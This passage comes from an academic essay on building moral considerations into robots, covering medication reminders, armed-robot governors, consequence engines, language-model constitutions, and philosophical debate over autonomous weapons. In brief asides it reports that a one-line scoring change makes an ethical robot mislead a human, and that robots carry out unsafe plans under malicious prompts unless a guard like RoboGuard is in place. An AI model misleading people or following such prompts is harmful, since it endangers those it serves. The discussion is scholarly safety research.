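The argument succeeds when nobody can intervene in time, the right action depends on facts about the people affected, every fixed default would be intolerable in more than a few cases, and confining the robot to an easier task would do people more harm than good. The case of the patient with low blood sugar meets the first three conditions. It also meets the fourth if the hospital has no safer way of getting glucose to her at night. A robot that treats her without supervision must represent both her resistance and the confusion that may explain it, and both must be able to change what the robot does.

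The robot may need only a much simpler way of taking into account the woman who refuses the sedative. It has to recognise her refusal, but the hospital can decide beforehand that the robot should then withhold the drug.

Engineering alone is enough when the robot's task doesn't affect anyone in a way that depends on what they want or need, or when stopping is safe no matter who is in front of it. A robot that carries clean sheets along a corridor needs good brakes and a reliable sensor. The bedside dispenser needs a lock and a button, as long as the patients who use it can decide for themselves.

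If a robot meets the conditions for the argument, it still has to have the considerations it needs, even when engineers cannot give it them. In that case, a hospital has a reason to send a nurse instead of the robot.

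## How moral considerations are built into robots with bounded tasks

Engineers have been trying to build moral considerations into robots since the mid-2000s, nearly always for one narrow job. Three early designs became well known: Michael and Susan Anderson's medication-reminder robot, Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" for armed robots, and Alan Winfield's "consequence engine". Learned systems have mostly replaced these designs but still reuse their ideas.

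### The Andersons' medication-reminder robot

The Andersons, a computer scientist and a philosopher, started from W. D. Ross's moral theory. Ross thought people have several *prima facie* duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and that each duty binds them unless a stronger one overrides it. He left people to judge by intuition which duty was stronger. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, object that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing. They wanted a rule a computer could learn from cases on which ethicists agree.

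They had already tried a simpler program, Jeremy, in which users rated how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be for each person, from 2 to −2. Jeremy multiplied each rating by the likelihood of that effect (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2) and recommended the action with the highest total. They moved on because a theory that only maximises pleasure could justify killing one person to save five.

Their next program, MedEthEx, advised health workers whose patient, a competent adult, had refused a treatment. The worker could accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scored both options on three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. For harm, +2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented. Doing good uses the same scale, but measures the patient's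 quality of life. For autonomy, trying again scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous and +1 if the worker doubts it. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands her situation, nobody is pressuring her, and pain, medication or irrational fear is not distorting her choice.

These scores allow 18 cases. The researchers gave the program the right answers to four of them, along with four wrong answers made by swapping the two actions. The program used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit every right example and no wrong one. The principle it found also gave the right answers in the other 14 cases. Under this principle, the health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would lead to any harm or to a severe loss of benefit.

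In one of the four training cases, a man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The worker should accept his refusal, even though he will probably die, because his decision is fully autonomous.

The Andersons then put a similar principle into a robot that acts on its own. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes how they programmed Nao, a small humanoid that could walk to a patient, bring her medicine, talk to her and e-mail an overseer, usually a doctor. The doctor first enters when the patient should take the drug, how much harm missing it could do and how soon, how much good the drug could do, and how soon she would lose that benefit. The robot uses these figures to update its scores as time passes. It reminds the patient only once the scores show that the gain justifies the intrusion, and contacts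 the doctor only when she could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

### One refusal in numbers

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give the scores for a patient who refuses her medicine when missing it could harm her. If the robot stays silent, it scores −1 for preventing harm and +1 for respecting autonomy. If it notifies the overseer, it scores +1 and −1. The robot subtracts the scores for silence from the scores for notifying:

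(1, −1) − (−1, 1) = (2, −2)

Notifying is therefore two degrees better at preventing harm and two degrees worse at respecting autonomy. If the robot simply added these differences, it would get zero and have no basis for choosing. Instead, it checks them against a principle learned from ethicists' verdicts, which favours notifying if any one of these conditions holds:

- Notifying is at least 1 degree better at preventing harm.
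- Notifying is at least 3 degrees better at doing good.
- Notifying is no more than 1 degree worse at preventing harm, 3 degrees worse at doing good and 1 degree worse at respecting autonomy.

The difference of 2 for harm meets the first condition, so the robot notifies the overseer.

Suppose instead that the drug would only make the patient a little more comfortable. Neither option leads to harm. Notifying now scores +1 for doing good, and staying silent scores −1. The differences are 0 for harm, 2 for doing good and −2 for autonomy. These differences meet none of the conditions, so the robot leaves the patient alone. If the drug could do her a great deal of good, the scores for doing good become +2 and −2, which raises the difference to 4, and the robot notifies.

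The adviser, MedEthEx, factored in whether a refusal was fully autonomous, but the robot treats every patient as a competent adult. It would report the man who refuses antibiotics on religious grounds just as readily as somebody too drowsy to understand the question. This is tolerable only because a report leaves the decision to a doctor, who can find out whether the patient is competent.

### How good is the learned principle?

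*Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes GenEth, a program that learns ethical principles in conversation with an ethicist. It starts from the principle that every action is as good as every other, and narrows this until it gives no wrong answers in the ethicist's cases. When two cases look identical but the ethicist judges them differently, the program prompts the ethicist to add a new duty or a finer scale. For example, an ethicist might say that a car should take control from one speeding driver but not from another. These verdicts contradict each other until she adds that the second driver is taking a passenger to hospital.

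GenEth keeps a principle as general as its examples allow. This helps the principle cover new cases, but it can produce strange results. For example, the last of the three conditions for notifying holds even if notifying is slightly worse than silence for all three duties. This condition remains because no training case ruled it out, and an ethicist would have to think of such a case to remove it.

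The Andersons tested GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched the system's in 123 of 140 cases, or about 88%, and the majority answer matched on every question. But about 60% of the questions came from cases the system had trained on, and one of the five was the project's ethicist, whose answers all matched the system's. The other four ethicists' answers matched in 95 of 112 cases, or about 85%.

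They disagreed with the system most about whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment, which is close to the question the ward robot faces. The Andersons reply that this domain is too sensitive for an autonomous system anyway, which would mean the ward robot should not decide its hardest case.

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to using ethicists' intuitions as training data at all. They argue that morally irrelevant details of a situation can sway people's intuitions, and they doubt that ethicists do much better. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect, since the survey they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour. They also point out that a machine cannot always avoid deciding a disputed case, because doing nothing is itself a choice.

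Their other objection concerns autonomy. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to imprison an innocent manager because this will raise its share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point, the wrong to the manager must count for more than 10,000 points to rule out the false testimony. With a single shareholder, 2 points would be enough. They see no reason why the manager's autonomy should be worth more when more people would profit from violating it.

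This arithmetic does not quite fit the Andersons' method, which compares each duty with a threshold and never adds the duties together. The method's scale also stops at 2, however many shareholders there are. But the objection still has some force, because two of the three conditions for notifying do not include autonomy, so a large enough benefit is sufficient no matter how much notifying intrudes on the patient.

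The Andersons' design at first handles the woman who refuses the sedative fairly well. Forcing treatment on a patient is never one of the robot's options. If the doctor has entered a risk that she will tear her stitches without the drug, the robot calls the nurse. Otherwise, it accepts her refusal. But the design includes no further step if nobody answers the call, so the patient with low blood sugar could die while the robot waits.

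Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later used the approach in a simulated robot and a real one for elderly care. In an expanded version of the design, the robot ranks six actions: charging its battery, reminding a patient, engaging with her, warning her, notifying someone else and looking for a task. It compares them on seven duties, including staying ready for use and preventing patients from remaining immobile for too long. Warning the patient scores −1 for autonomy and notifying someone else scores −2, so notifying counts as the greater intrusion.

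The Andersons regard their robot as an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would probably disagree, since they argue that a machine that only receives numbers for possible outcomes and calculates the best choice is still an implicit agent. The doctor supplies the robot's most important numbers, but the robot does represent how its actions affect the patient, and these representations change what it does.

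### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, published his design for armed robots in the late 2000s. He believes that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. His design places a component called the governor between the weapon and the part of the robot that proposes an attack, and the weapon cannot fire unless the governor allows it.

The governor checks each proposed attack against a set of prohibitions and a set of obligations. The prohibitions come mainly from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking civilians. The obligations come from the mission's orders and rules of engagement, and identify targets that the robot must attack. The governor permits an attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does.

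If an attack passes this check, a component then estimates the collateral harm. It searches the available weapons, ways of aiming them and firing positions for a combination that will probably destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and their property. The limit on acceptable harm depends on the target's military importance. If every combination exceeds the limit, the robot does not fire.

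Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation. One mission was based on a 2006 incident in which an American drone observed a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral, and American forces held their fire because the fighters were in a cemetery. The simulated aircraft also held its fire, because the governor treated the cemetery as a protected site. A related component, the ethical adaptor, disables classes of weapon if the robot's attacks do more harm than predicted. Arkin calls the variable that controls this "guilt", though the design doesn't require the robot to feel any.

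Arkin confines such robots to narrow missions, such as clearing a building, countering snipers or guarding a demilitarised zone, and wants them to work alongside soldiers instead of replacing them. In these missions, commanders and lawyers can write down most of the rules beforehand, and the robot should meet few civilians. But in a counter-insurgency, fighters dress like civilians, and whether somebody is a lawful target may depend on intentions that no sensor can detect.

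The governor's decisions are only as reliable as the information it receives. A governor on the ship's gun would still let it fire on a fishing boat that the classifier had mistaken for an attacker. Requiring near-certainty before firing would protect more fishing crews, but would also let through more boats full of explosives.

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues class a vehicle with Arkin's governor as an implicit ethical agent. This seems right for a prohibition that only removes an option, such as a ban on firing at anything within a marked area. The estimate of collateral harm, however, represents what an attack would do to the people nearby and can make the robot choose another weapon or none, so it meets the definition of an internal moral consideration. Still, the robot considers these people only after a human has decided which targets are worth attacking.

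### Winfield's consequence engine

Winfield's robot predicts the consequences of actions instead of consulting a list of duties or prohibitions. In the collection by Poulsen and colleagues, he describes his work as a scientific attempt to find out whether a computer can model moral behaviour, and says he is sceptical about using such robots in the real world. He is convinced that ethical behaviour requires an agent to represent itself and others and to predict the consequences of all their actions.

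The consequence engine is a simulator inside the robot that models the robot, the people near it and their surroundings. About twice a second, it simulates the robot's possible next moves, predicts what would happen to the robot and the people, and scores each result for safety. If the human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot picks a move that is safe for itself and continues with its task. Otherwise, it picks the move that leaves the human safest, even if this puts the robot in danger.

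Winfield and his colleagues Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu tested the design in 2014 with e-pucks, wheeled robots a few centimetres across. One e-puck had the consequence engine, and others without it stood in for humans. When a single "human" headed towards an area representing a hole in the ground, the robot with the engine reliably left its course to block the way, and the "human" turned aside to avoid a collision.

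The researchers then had two humans head for the hole at the same time. The robot saved neither in 14 of 33 runs, both in a few, and one in the rest. It often failed because it chose again at every update which human to save. After it had set off towards one, a small change in the humans' positions could reverse its choice, and it would turn back towards the other until it was too late to save either.

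Making the robot finish any rescue it had begun would probably have saved more of the humans. But the robot might then have kept going towards someone who had already turned away from the hole while the other person fell in. Winfield's team could have added a rule for choosing between two people in equal danger, but the engine itself provides no reason to prefer either.

Prediction was unusually easy in these trials because the "humans" were robots running a simple program that the consequence engine could simulate. A patient recovering from an anaesthetic is much harder to predict. The engine also scored only physical safety, so the woman's refusal of the sedative would not affect its choice.

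In 2018, Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield showed that a tiny change to the code can corrupt an ethical robot. In their guessing game, a robot could help a human find the option that won a prize. The ethical version scored each of its possible actions by how well the human would do. When the robot instead scored them by how well it would do itself, it competed for the prize, and when it scored them by how badly the human would do, it misled the human. All three versions used the same predictions. To prevent harm, a robot has to predict what would hurt someone, and anyone who changes the scoring can use those predictions to cause harm.

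Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Winfield later applied formal verification to a consequence engine, using software to prove that it always picks the option its ethical rules rank highest. The proof does not establish that the engine's predictions are accurate or that its rules are good.

### Learning from reasons

The early designs depend on people to specify duties, constraints or scores for a small set of actions. Many newer robots learn their behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn more numerical rewards. Designers could add a reward for ethical behaviour. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, observes that this tends to build in consequentialism, the view that only an action's consequences make it right or wrong. She wants a design that does not depend on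 any one moral theory, because none is generally accepted.

In her example, a robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It may bump into people and knock them into the river, and people sometimes fall in by themselves. They cannot get out without help and soon drown. An ordinary learning robot rewarded only for deliveries would ignore them.

Dargasz adds a reasoning unit, which uses rules to derive obligations from facts. If somebody is in the water, the robot has a reason to rescue them. If somebody is on the bridge, it has a reason not to push them off. When the robot cannot satisfy both obligations, it follows the one with higher priority. The logic comes from the philosopher John Horty.

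Different parts of the robot then carry out these obligations. A "shield" can enforce the ban on pushing by blocking any move that would violate it. A rescue takes a series of suitable moves, which a shield cannot produce, so a neural network trained for rescues takes over and the package has to wait. Engineers can therefore use established safety methods to enforce prohibitions without relying on them to make the robot help people.

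The robot learns its reasons from a "moral judge", which could be a group of people with a stake in what it does. At first, the robot might pass a drowning person and carry on with its delivery. The judge then tells it that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds the corresponding rule. It can learn its priorities in the same way. Like GenEth, the robot learns from verdicts on cases, but the judge names the reason the robot overlooked and does not have to score every duty.

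Dargasz built a prototype and tested it in simulated bridge worlds, with a program acting as the judge. The prototype learnt to infer its obligations from the judge's feedback and adapted its behaviour to them. She calls the results promising but discusses several limitations, including that the robot neglects consequences and their probabilities.

In one of Dargasz's own examples, a robot that has learnt to rank rescue above not pushing might knock one person off a bridge to reach another who is drowning. Dargasz suggests that this would be morally justifiable because the robot acts on sound reasoning. Many people would first want to know whether the robot could save both, and how likely the first person was to drown after being pushed. A fixed ranking of reasons doesn't settle either question, whereas Winfield's engine is at least designed to predict who will end up in the water.

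On the ward, however, Dargasz's design, unlike Winfield's, could represent a patient's refusal as a reason to withhold a drug, and dangerous confusion with low blood sugar as a stronger reason to treat her. Its judge could teach it both. In a simulation, the program can have definite information about whether somebody is in the water, but nobody can give a ward robot equally definite information about a patient's state of mind.

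### Written rules for robots that use language models

Large models trained on text and images can now turn an instruction such as "clear the table" into a plan for a robot. They recognise far more objects and situations than the early designs could, so developers cannot list every harmful action in advance. One way to restrict a model is to give it a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that it uses to choose or evaluate plans.

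Google DeepMind used a written set of rules, or constitution, in AutoRT, a system it announced in January 2024. A language model proposed tasks for robots in office buildings and rejected those that broke the rules. The constitution began with a version of Asimov's ban on injuring humans, followed by more practical rules, such as not attempting tasks that involve people, animals or sharp objects. Over seven months, the robots carried out about 77,000 trials, with as many as 20 working at once. As further safeguards, the robots stopped if the force on their joints became too great, and a human supervisor with an off switch kept them in sight.

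In 2025, researchers at the same company released the ASIMOV benchmark to test what they call semantic safety. A robot may put a cup down without hitting anything and still endanger someone, because the cup contains bleach or because it contains hot coffee and a toddler is reaching for it. The researchers generated dangerous situations from hospital injury reports and pictures of real scenes, then compared models' judgements about them with people's.

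They also had models write constitutions from this material and amend the rules to allow for exceptions. Judgements made with the best of these constitutions matched people's in 84.3% of cases, a higher rate than with no constitution or with rules written by people. That still leaves a mismatch in about one case in six, which would be far too many for a robot giving injections.

A successor, ASIMOV-2.0, was released in September 2025 and adds realistic images and videos in which a safe situation becomes dangerous. It tests whether a model notices the risk and when it would intervene, which is closer to what a nurse does at a bedside. But a model that correctly outputs "stop" for a video may still control an arm that fails to stop. A perfect score also would not show that the model could resist someone trying to talk it into causing harm.

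Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania addressed this last problem in 2025 with RoboGuard, which resembles Arkin's governor. A separate language model, which users cannot prompt, turns general safety rules into precise constraints for the robot's current surroundings. Conventional software then makes the robot's plan comply with them. In tests with malicious prompts, robots carried out unsafe plans 92% of the time without RoboGuard and less than 2.5% with it. Like the governor, RoboGuard depends on accurate information about the robot's surroundings.

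### The designs side by side

The designs differ in whom they take into account and in what the robot can do when it should not simply continue its task.

| Design | Whose interests count | What it weighs | Refusing or calling for help | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Andersons' reminder robot | The patient | Harm, benefit and autonomy | Can leave the patient alone or notify an overseer | Simulation and prototype robots |
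| Arkin's governor | Civilians near a target | Prohibitions, obligations, and collateral harm against the target's importance | Can block an attack | Simulation |
| Winfield's consequence engine | Every "human" in its model | Predicted physical safety | Can leave its own task to protect someone, but does not call for help | Small robots in a laboratory |
| Dargasz's reason-based robot | People on the bridge or in the water | Reasons in order of priority | Can put its delivery aside for a rescue, but does not call for help | Simulation |
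| Robot constitutions | Anyone the model recognises as affected | Written rules, as the model interprets them | Can reject a task, and can call for help if developers provide a way | Benchmarks, and supervised robots in offices |

Only the robots with a constitution have worked outside a laboratory on any scale, and they did so while a person who could switch them off watched. Their 77,000 trials therefore provide little evidence of how such robots would behave unsupervised. The constitution also kept them away from tasks that involved people, whereas the ward robot works with patients all night.

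A language model would probably be the best of these systems at recognizing that a patient who turns her face to the wall is refusing her drug, but its next action would be harder to predict. The Andersons' robot is more predictable because anyone can check its sums, but a doctor has to give it nearly all the information that matters about the patient. Engineers could combine the two by having a model interpret the scene and a short, fixed set of rules choose the action. The hospital could then inspect the rules, but it would still have to find out how often the model mistakes a refusal for restless turning in bed.

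## Whether only a full moral agent may decide

Even if engineers solved this problem and the ward robot recognised a refusal as reliably as a good nurse does, many philosophers would still object to leaving it alone with the woman, because it would not be a moral agent. They have developed their reasons mostly by discussing weapons. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) looked for objections to autonomous weapons that no improvement in technology could answer. They thought the familiar objections either depended on faults that engineers might fix, such as poor target recognition, or would also forbid driverless cars.

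### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

One of their objections is that moral judgement is uncodifiable, meaning that nobody can turn it into a complete set of rules. The philosopher John Danaher sets out the core of the argument in *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. With two more steps, it applies to any robot that decides alone:

1. A robot can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce moral judgement to a complete set of rules, because computers run on step-by-step instructions.
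2. Nobody can reduce moral judgement to such a set.
3. So no robot can exercise moral judgement.
4. Whoever makes a morally significant decision alone must exercise moral judgement.
5. So no robot should make such a decision alone.

Some philosophers have defended the premise that nobody can write the rules. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, there would be cases in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. Jonathan Dancy defends a more radical view called moral particularism, on which a fact that favours an action in one situation may count against it in another. For example, the fact that a joke will make people laugh is usually a reason to tell it, but at a funeral it may be a reason not to. Even philosophers who believe in general principles tend to accept that people need judgement to apply them. If a hospital adopts the principle that nurses must respect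 a lucid patient's refusal, somebody still has to judge whether a particular patient is lucid.

Dancy discussed machines directly in 2011, in an online exchange about Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines*. Allen had begun the essay by saying that machines capable of following moral principles still seemed a long way off. Dancy replied that one need not accept the theoretical assumption that principles are required. In his view, a machine needs to pick the most appropriate option in a new situation, whatever makes it appropriate. He gave the example of negligence. No general criteria determine whether somebody has been negligent, but people who understand the concept can tell in each case, so American law leaves the matter to the jury.

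Allen replied that he and Dancy agreed about more than Dancy supposed. He treats "maximise overall well-being" as a rule of thumb, one that has exceptions but draws attention to something that often matters. He also doubts that any higher principle settles what to do when rules of thumb conflict. Both men therefore accept something close to the second premise.

Dancy, the best-known opponent of moral principles, left open the possibility that machines could make moral judgements. He suggested that connectionist machines, which are artificial neural networks, might learn from earlier cases under guidance, much as children do. Engineers might then copy the skill from one machine to another, whereas each child has to learn it afresh. When Allen took him to be saying that nobody knew how to build a machine with subtle judgement, Dancy replied that he had meant nobody knew how to build one that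 followed moral principles in the right way, and that engineers should stop trying to.

Danaher makes a similar reply to Purves and colleagues, who rely on Hubert Dreyfus's claim that a list of instructions can never capture the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. The instructions that programmers write for a neural network describe how to adjust numbers after a mistake and contain nothing about negligence or consent. The network can learn to respond to patterns that nobody has put into words and that perhaps nobody could.

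The argument as stated therefore does not apply to learned systems, but they still have to be shown to judge well. That is difficult if, as Dancy's view suggests, a small difference between two situations can reverse the right answer, because a network may do well on thousands of cases and miss the one detail that matters in the next.

Purves and colleagues could still argue that judgement requires consciousness or practical wisdom, and that no computer can have either. They insist that this claim, if true, holds for every future machine. But such a broad claim needs strong evidence, and Danaher thinks the evidence here consists of deeply uncertain metaphysical assumptions.

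### Does a narrow task help?

A robot with one job deals with fewer kinds of facts than a person does in ordinary life. This alone does not answer Purves and colleagues, who already have in mind narrow machines that could not play chess or diagnose an illness. The Andersons' reminder robot has a very narrow job, but a doctor still has to judge how much harm a missed dose could do.

The philosopher Susanne Burri makes a better argument from the limits on a robot's task. In a passage quoted in *A case for “killer robots”*, she argues that autonomous weapons do not need to be sophisticated moral deliberators, as long as a conscientious commander sends them only where they can identify sufficient conditions for harming someone permissibly. A sufficient condition is much easier to write down than a full account of right and wrong, because it can leave out many cases in which the action would also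 be right.

The ward robot's condition for injecting a sedative might be that the wristband matches, the patient is awake, and she has just said yes to this drug. Some patients who wanted the drug will lie awake without it because they mumbled. A strict particularist would add that even a clear yes might not make the injection right, for instance if the patient agreed because she mistook the robot for her late husband. The hospital can accept such cases if they are rare and do little harm.

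A sufficient condition is harder to find for the ship's gun. A fast, silent boat on a direct course may be an attacker or a fishing crew in trouble. Commanders who followed Burri's advice would not leave the gun in automatic mode in a strait full of fishing boats.

The remaining premise to question is that deciding alone requires moral judgement. Danaher separates three kinds of mistake: missing a relevant fact, judging the facts wrongly, and carrying out a sound decision badly, for instance too late. He imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who still selects the wrong target 20% of the time, because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a weapon incapable of moral judgement that selects the wrong target 5% of the time. The figures are invented, but the example shows that sound judgement is only one of the things that protect people. Purves and colleagues concede some of this, but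 reply that the weapon would still not be acting for the right reasons.

### Does a robot need the right reasons?

Their argument from reasons runs as follows:

1. Whoever decides whether another person lives or dies must act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires.
3. Robots do not have these mental states.
4. So robots must not decide whether people live or die.

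In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) explains where the first premise comes from. Traditional just war theory requires states to go to war with the right intention, such as defending themselves and restoring peace. Purves and colleagues extend this requirement to what each soldier does during the war. They ask readers to imagine a sociopath who joins the army of a country that is defending itself. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he doesn't see harm to others as a reason to avoid an action. He likes following orders, so he kills many enemy soldiers and obeys every rule of war. They argue that anyone troubled by sending him into battle should be equally troubled by sending an autonomous weapon.

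They also compare two cases in which somebody gives Mary flowers. In one he wants to cheer her up, and in the other he wants to make her boyfriend jealous. Mary gets the same flowers in both cases, but only the first gift is generous.

A similar pair of cases on the ward helps show why motive matters. Two nurses on different nights leave the sedative in its packet, one because the woman has refused it and the other because he wants to get back to the football. The woman is undisturbed on both nights, but the second nurse would inject her if that were quicker than arguing with her. People care about motives partly because they indicate what someone will do when circumstances change.

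A robot that withheld the drug whenever a patient refused, even when this was inconvenient, would behave like the first nurse in all these variations. It would meet the tracking condition without having any motive. Unlike the nurse, it would deserve no credit, but that seems a poor reason to deny the patient a reliable robot.

The sociopath seems more disturbing than this robot, perhaps because people doubt that a man indifferent to suffering would keep obeying the rules when doing so was against his interests. In the example, he obeys them by stipulation, but readers may be unable to set their doubts aside. A robot has no interests that could tempt it to break the rules, although it can break them by mistake. Purves and colleagues reply that a few sociopaths slipping past recruiters is different from a policy of deploying them in large numbers, which an army of autonomous weapons would resemble.

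Two of the three have since pointed out a weakness in the argument. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observe that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. Garry Young goes further in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022). He prefers weapons that cannot act for the wrong reasons even to ordinary troops who will probably act for the right ones, and thinks that reasons alone would favour human soldiers only if they were ideal. His view depends on a bad motive being considerably worse than none, which is plausible for a soldier who kills out of hatred but less so for one who is merely bored.

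Purves and colleagues hold that the lack of right reasons always counts against using an autonomous weapon, but that a large enough reduction in wrongful deaths could outweigh it. They accept that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be better in one important respect than a mine that kills whoever steps on it, even though only the first would select its victims, and would do so without the right reasons.

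### Whose reasons count?

Dombrovszki replies that in an army the commanders' intentions are the ones that matter, because the chain of command makes them responsible for what soldiers do. He also thinks Purves and colleagues overlook the intentions of the developers, who deliberately leave out a moral sense so that the weapon will follow orders precisely. MacIntosh compares deploying a robot to deputising a soldier, a police officer or a lawyer. The comparison supports the idea that people can act through others, but a police officer can also refuse an order that she finds to be wrong when she reaches the scene.

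In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), Michael Robillard argues that the objection rests on an incoherent idea of a weapon that makes genuine decisions but is not morally responsible for them. His shorter version for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017), concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". If he is right, only people's reasons can justify or condemn what the weapon does.

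Robillard is probably right about justification, but his charge of incoherence depends on a demanding sense of "decision". The ward robot decides only in the weaker sense that applies to machines, and people remain responsible for letting it decide.

A robot can also do something that nobody had a good reason to do, even though everyone involved meant well. This would happen if the robot injected the woman with the sedative against her will. The pharmacist had a good reason to put the sedative on the list, but did so before she refused it.

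The result is different if the hospital has thought about refusals and instructed the robot to respect them. Somebody's respect for patients then explains why the robot withholds the drug. The reasons of the people who deploy a robot can therefore take the place of its own in the kinds of situation they have considered, provided the robot can recognise those situations.

Purves and colleagues say much less about medicine, but they do discuss driverless cars, which they think are easier to justify than weapons because cars have a peaceful purpose and rarely face lethal choices. By that reasoning, the ward robot is more like a car than like the ship's gun. But they also say that any artificial intelligence should have to meet a high standard before it makes morally serious decisions, and that perhaps none could.

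### The argument from sentience

The first nurse may have given the woman something that the robot cannot. She understood what it would be like to lie there and have a stranger push a drug into her arm. Carissa Véliz makes this kind of understanding essential to moral agency in her 2021 article *Moral zombies*. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz argues that algorithms resemble zombies in the respects that matter to morality:

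1. A moral agent must understand what its actions do to others.
2. To understand what it means to hurt someone, an agent must have experienced pain.
3. Algorithms experience nothing.
4. So algorithms are not moral agents.

She writes that, for an algorithm, values can at most be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. This describes the Andersons' robot quite accurately.

The premise about experience is too strong if it means that people can understand only the pains they have felt. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can still know that it is wrong to break somebody's arm. Véliz could reply that they have felt grief, fear and loneliness, and can work out from these what a broken arm is like for others, whereas a robot has no feelings to start from. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, likewise find it plausible that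 robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that human moral decisions depend on.

Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that algorithms are not moral agents. To conclude that they may not make morally significant decisions, we would also need the premise that only moral agents may make such decisions. Véliz's concern is partly that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable, but people can answer for what a robot with limited autonomy does. The additional premise needs other support, which the argument from dignity is meant to provide.

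### The argument from dignity

Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported to the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines lack morality and mortality and so should not have power over life and death. Peter Asaro had argued a year earlier that people may not delegate the decision to use lethal force to an automated process, because somebody has to consider whether taking this particular life is justified. Their shared argument has roughly these steps:

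1. To kill a person without violating their dignity, someone who grasps the value of their life must first consider whether to take it.
2. A robot cannot grasp the value of a life.
3. So when a robot alone decides whom to kill, the killing violates the victim's dignity, even if the victim was a lawful target.

Diplomats now use this argument in negotiations over autonomous weapons. Critics usually reply that the first premise would also imply that artillery and cruise missiles are wrong, since a gunner twenty kilometres away knows nothing about the people the shell will hit. Defenders of the dignity argument can say that the gunner at least chose the target, but if he chose a road junction, nobody considered the life of the driver who happened to be crossing it.

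In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy, but he admits that the strongest version of this argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the people who launch it are the killers and the robot is only their means, then whether they show disrespect depends on convention, much as spitting on a grave is disrespectful because people understand it as an insult. A robot with limited autonomy pursues a goal that others set, so it is easier to describe as a means than the more independent machines in Sparrow's earlier article are. Sparrow also grants in the 2016 paper that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged.

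Skerker and colleagues try to give the dignity argument a basis other than convention. On their account, people who become soldiers give up the right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and enemy soldiers do the same in return. Soldiers give up this right only to beings who can have duties, because the arrangement requires each side to recognise the worth of the lives it may take. A robot has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die, so it cannot be a party to this arrangement.

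Skerker and colleagues also argue that a soldier cannot pass his permission on to a robot. Similarly, a client who lets her accountant read her financial documents has not agreed to let him send them to another firm, and an executive cannot hand over his authority in a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. They see no such problem with a rifle, because the soldier himself chooses the target.

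They admit that their picture of war is controversial and say they aim more to explain people's aversion to killing by robots than to convince sceptics. One of the three does not even share the feeling that death by robot is worse than death by terrorist. Their account also applies to fewer cases than it first appears to. If the people in the boat are trying to blow up the ship, their attack makes them liable to force, whatever rights they gave up when they joined an armed group. If they are a fishing crew, they have not given up their right not to be targeted, and an officer who shot them would wrong them just as much as the gun would. The arrangement between soldiers distinguishes the gun from the officer only when someone's permission to kill depends on that arrangement.

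### What would the people in the boat choose?

The fishing crew want to survive, so if the gun mistakes fishing boats for attackers less often than the officers do, the crew have a strong reason to prefer it, however little it understands about them. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) defends some autonomous weapons along these lines, by asking whether they distribute the risks of war fairly. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, in Dakota Digital Review, also judges such weapons against the average human soldier rather than moral perfection.

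A defender of dignity can reply that people are sometimes owed a particular kind of decision even when another would serve them better. An innocent defendant facing misleading evidence might have a better chance with a coin toss, but the court still owes her a trial. This is a good reply when there is time for something like a trial, but an officer on the ship with only a few seconds would hardly reflect on the value of the lives in the boat either. If dignity requires such reflection, neither the officer nor the gun can provide it, and the crew might as well use whichever is more accurate.

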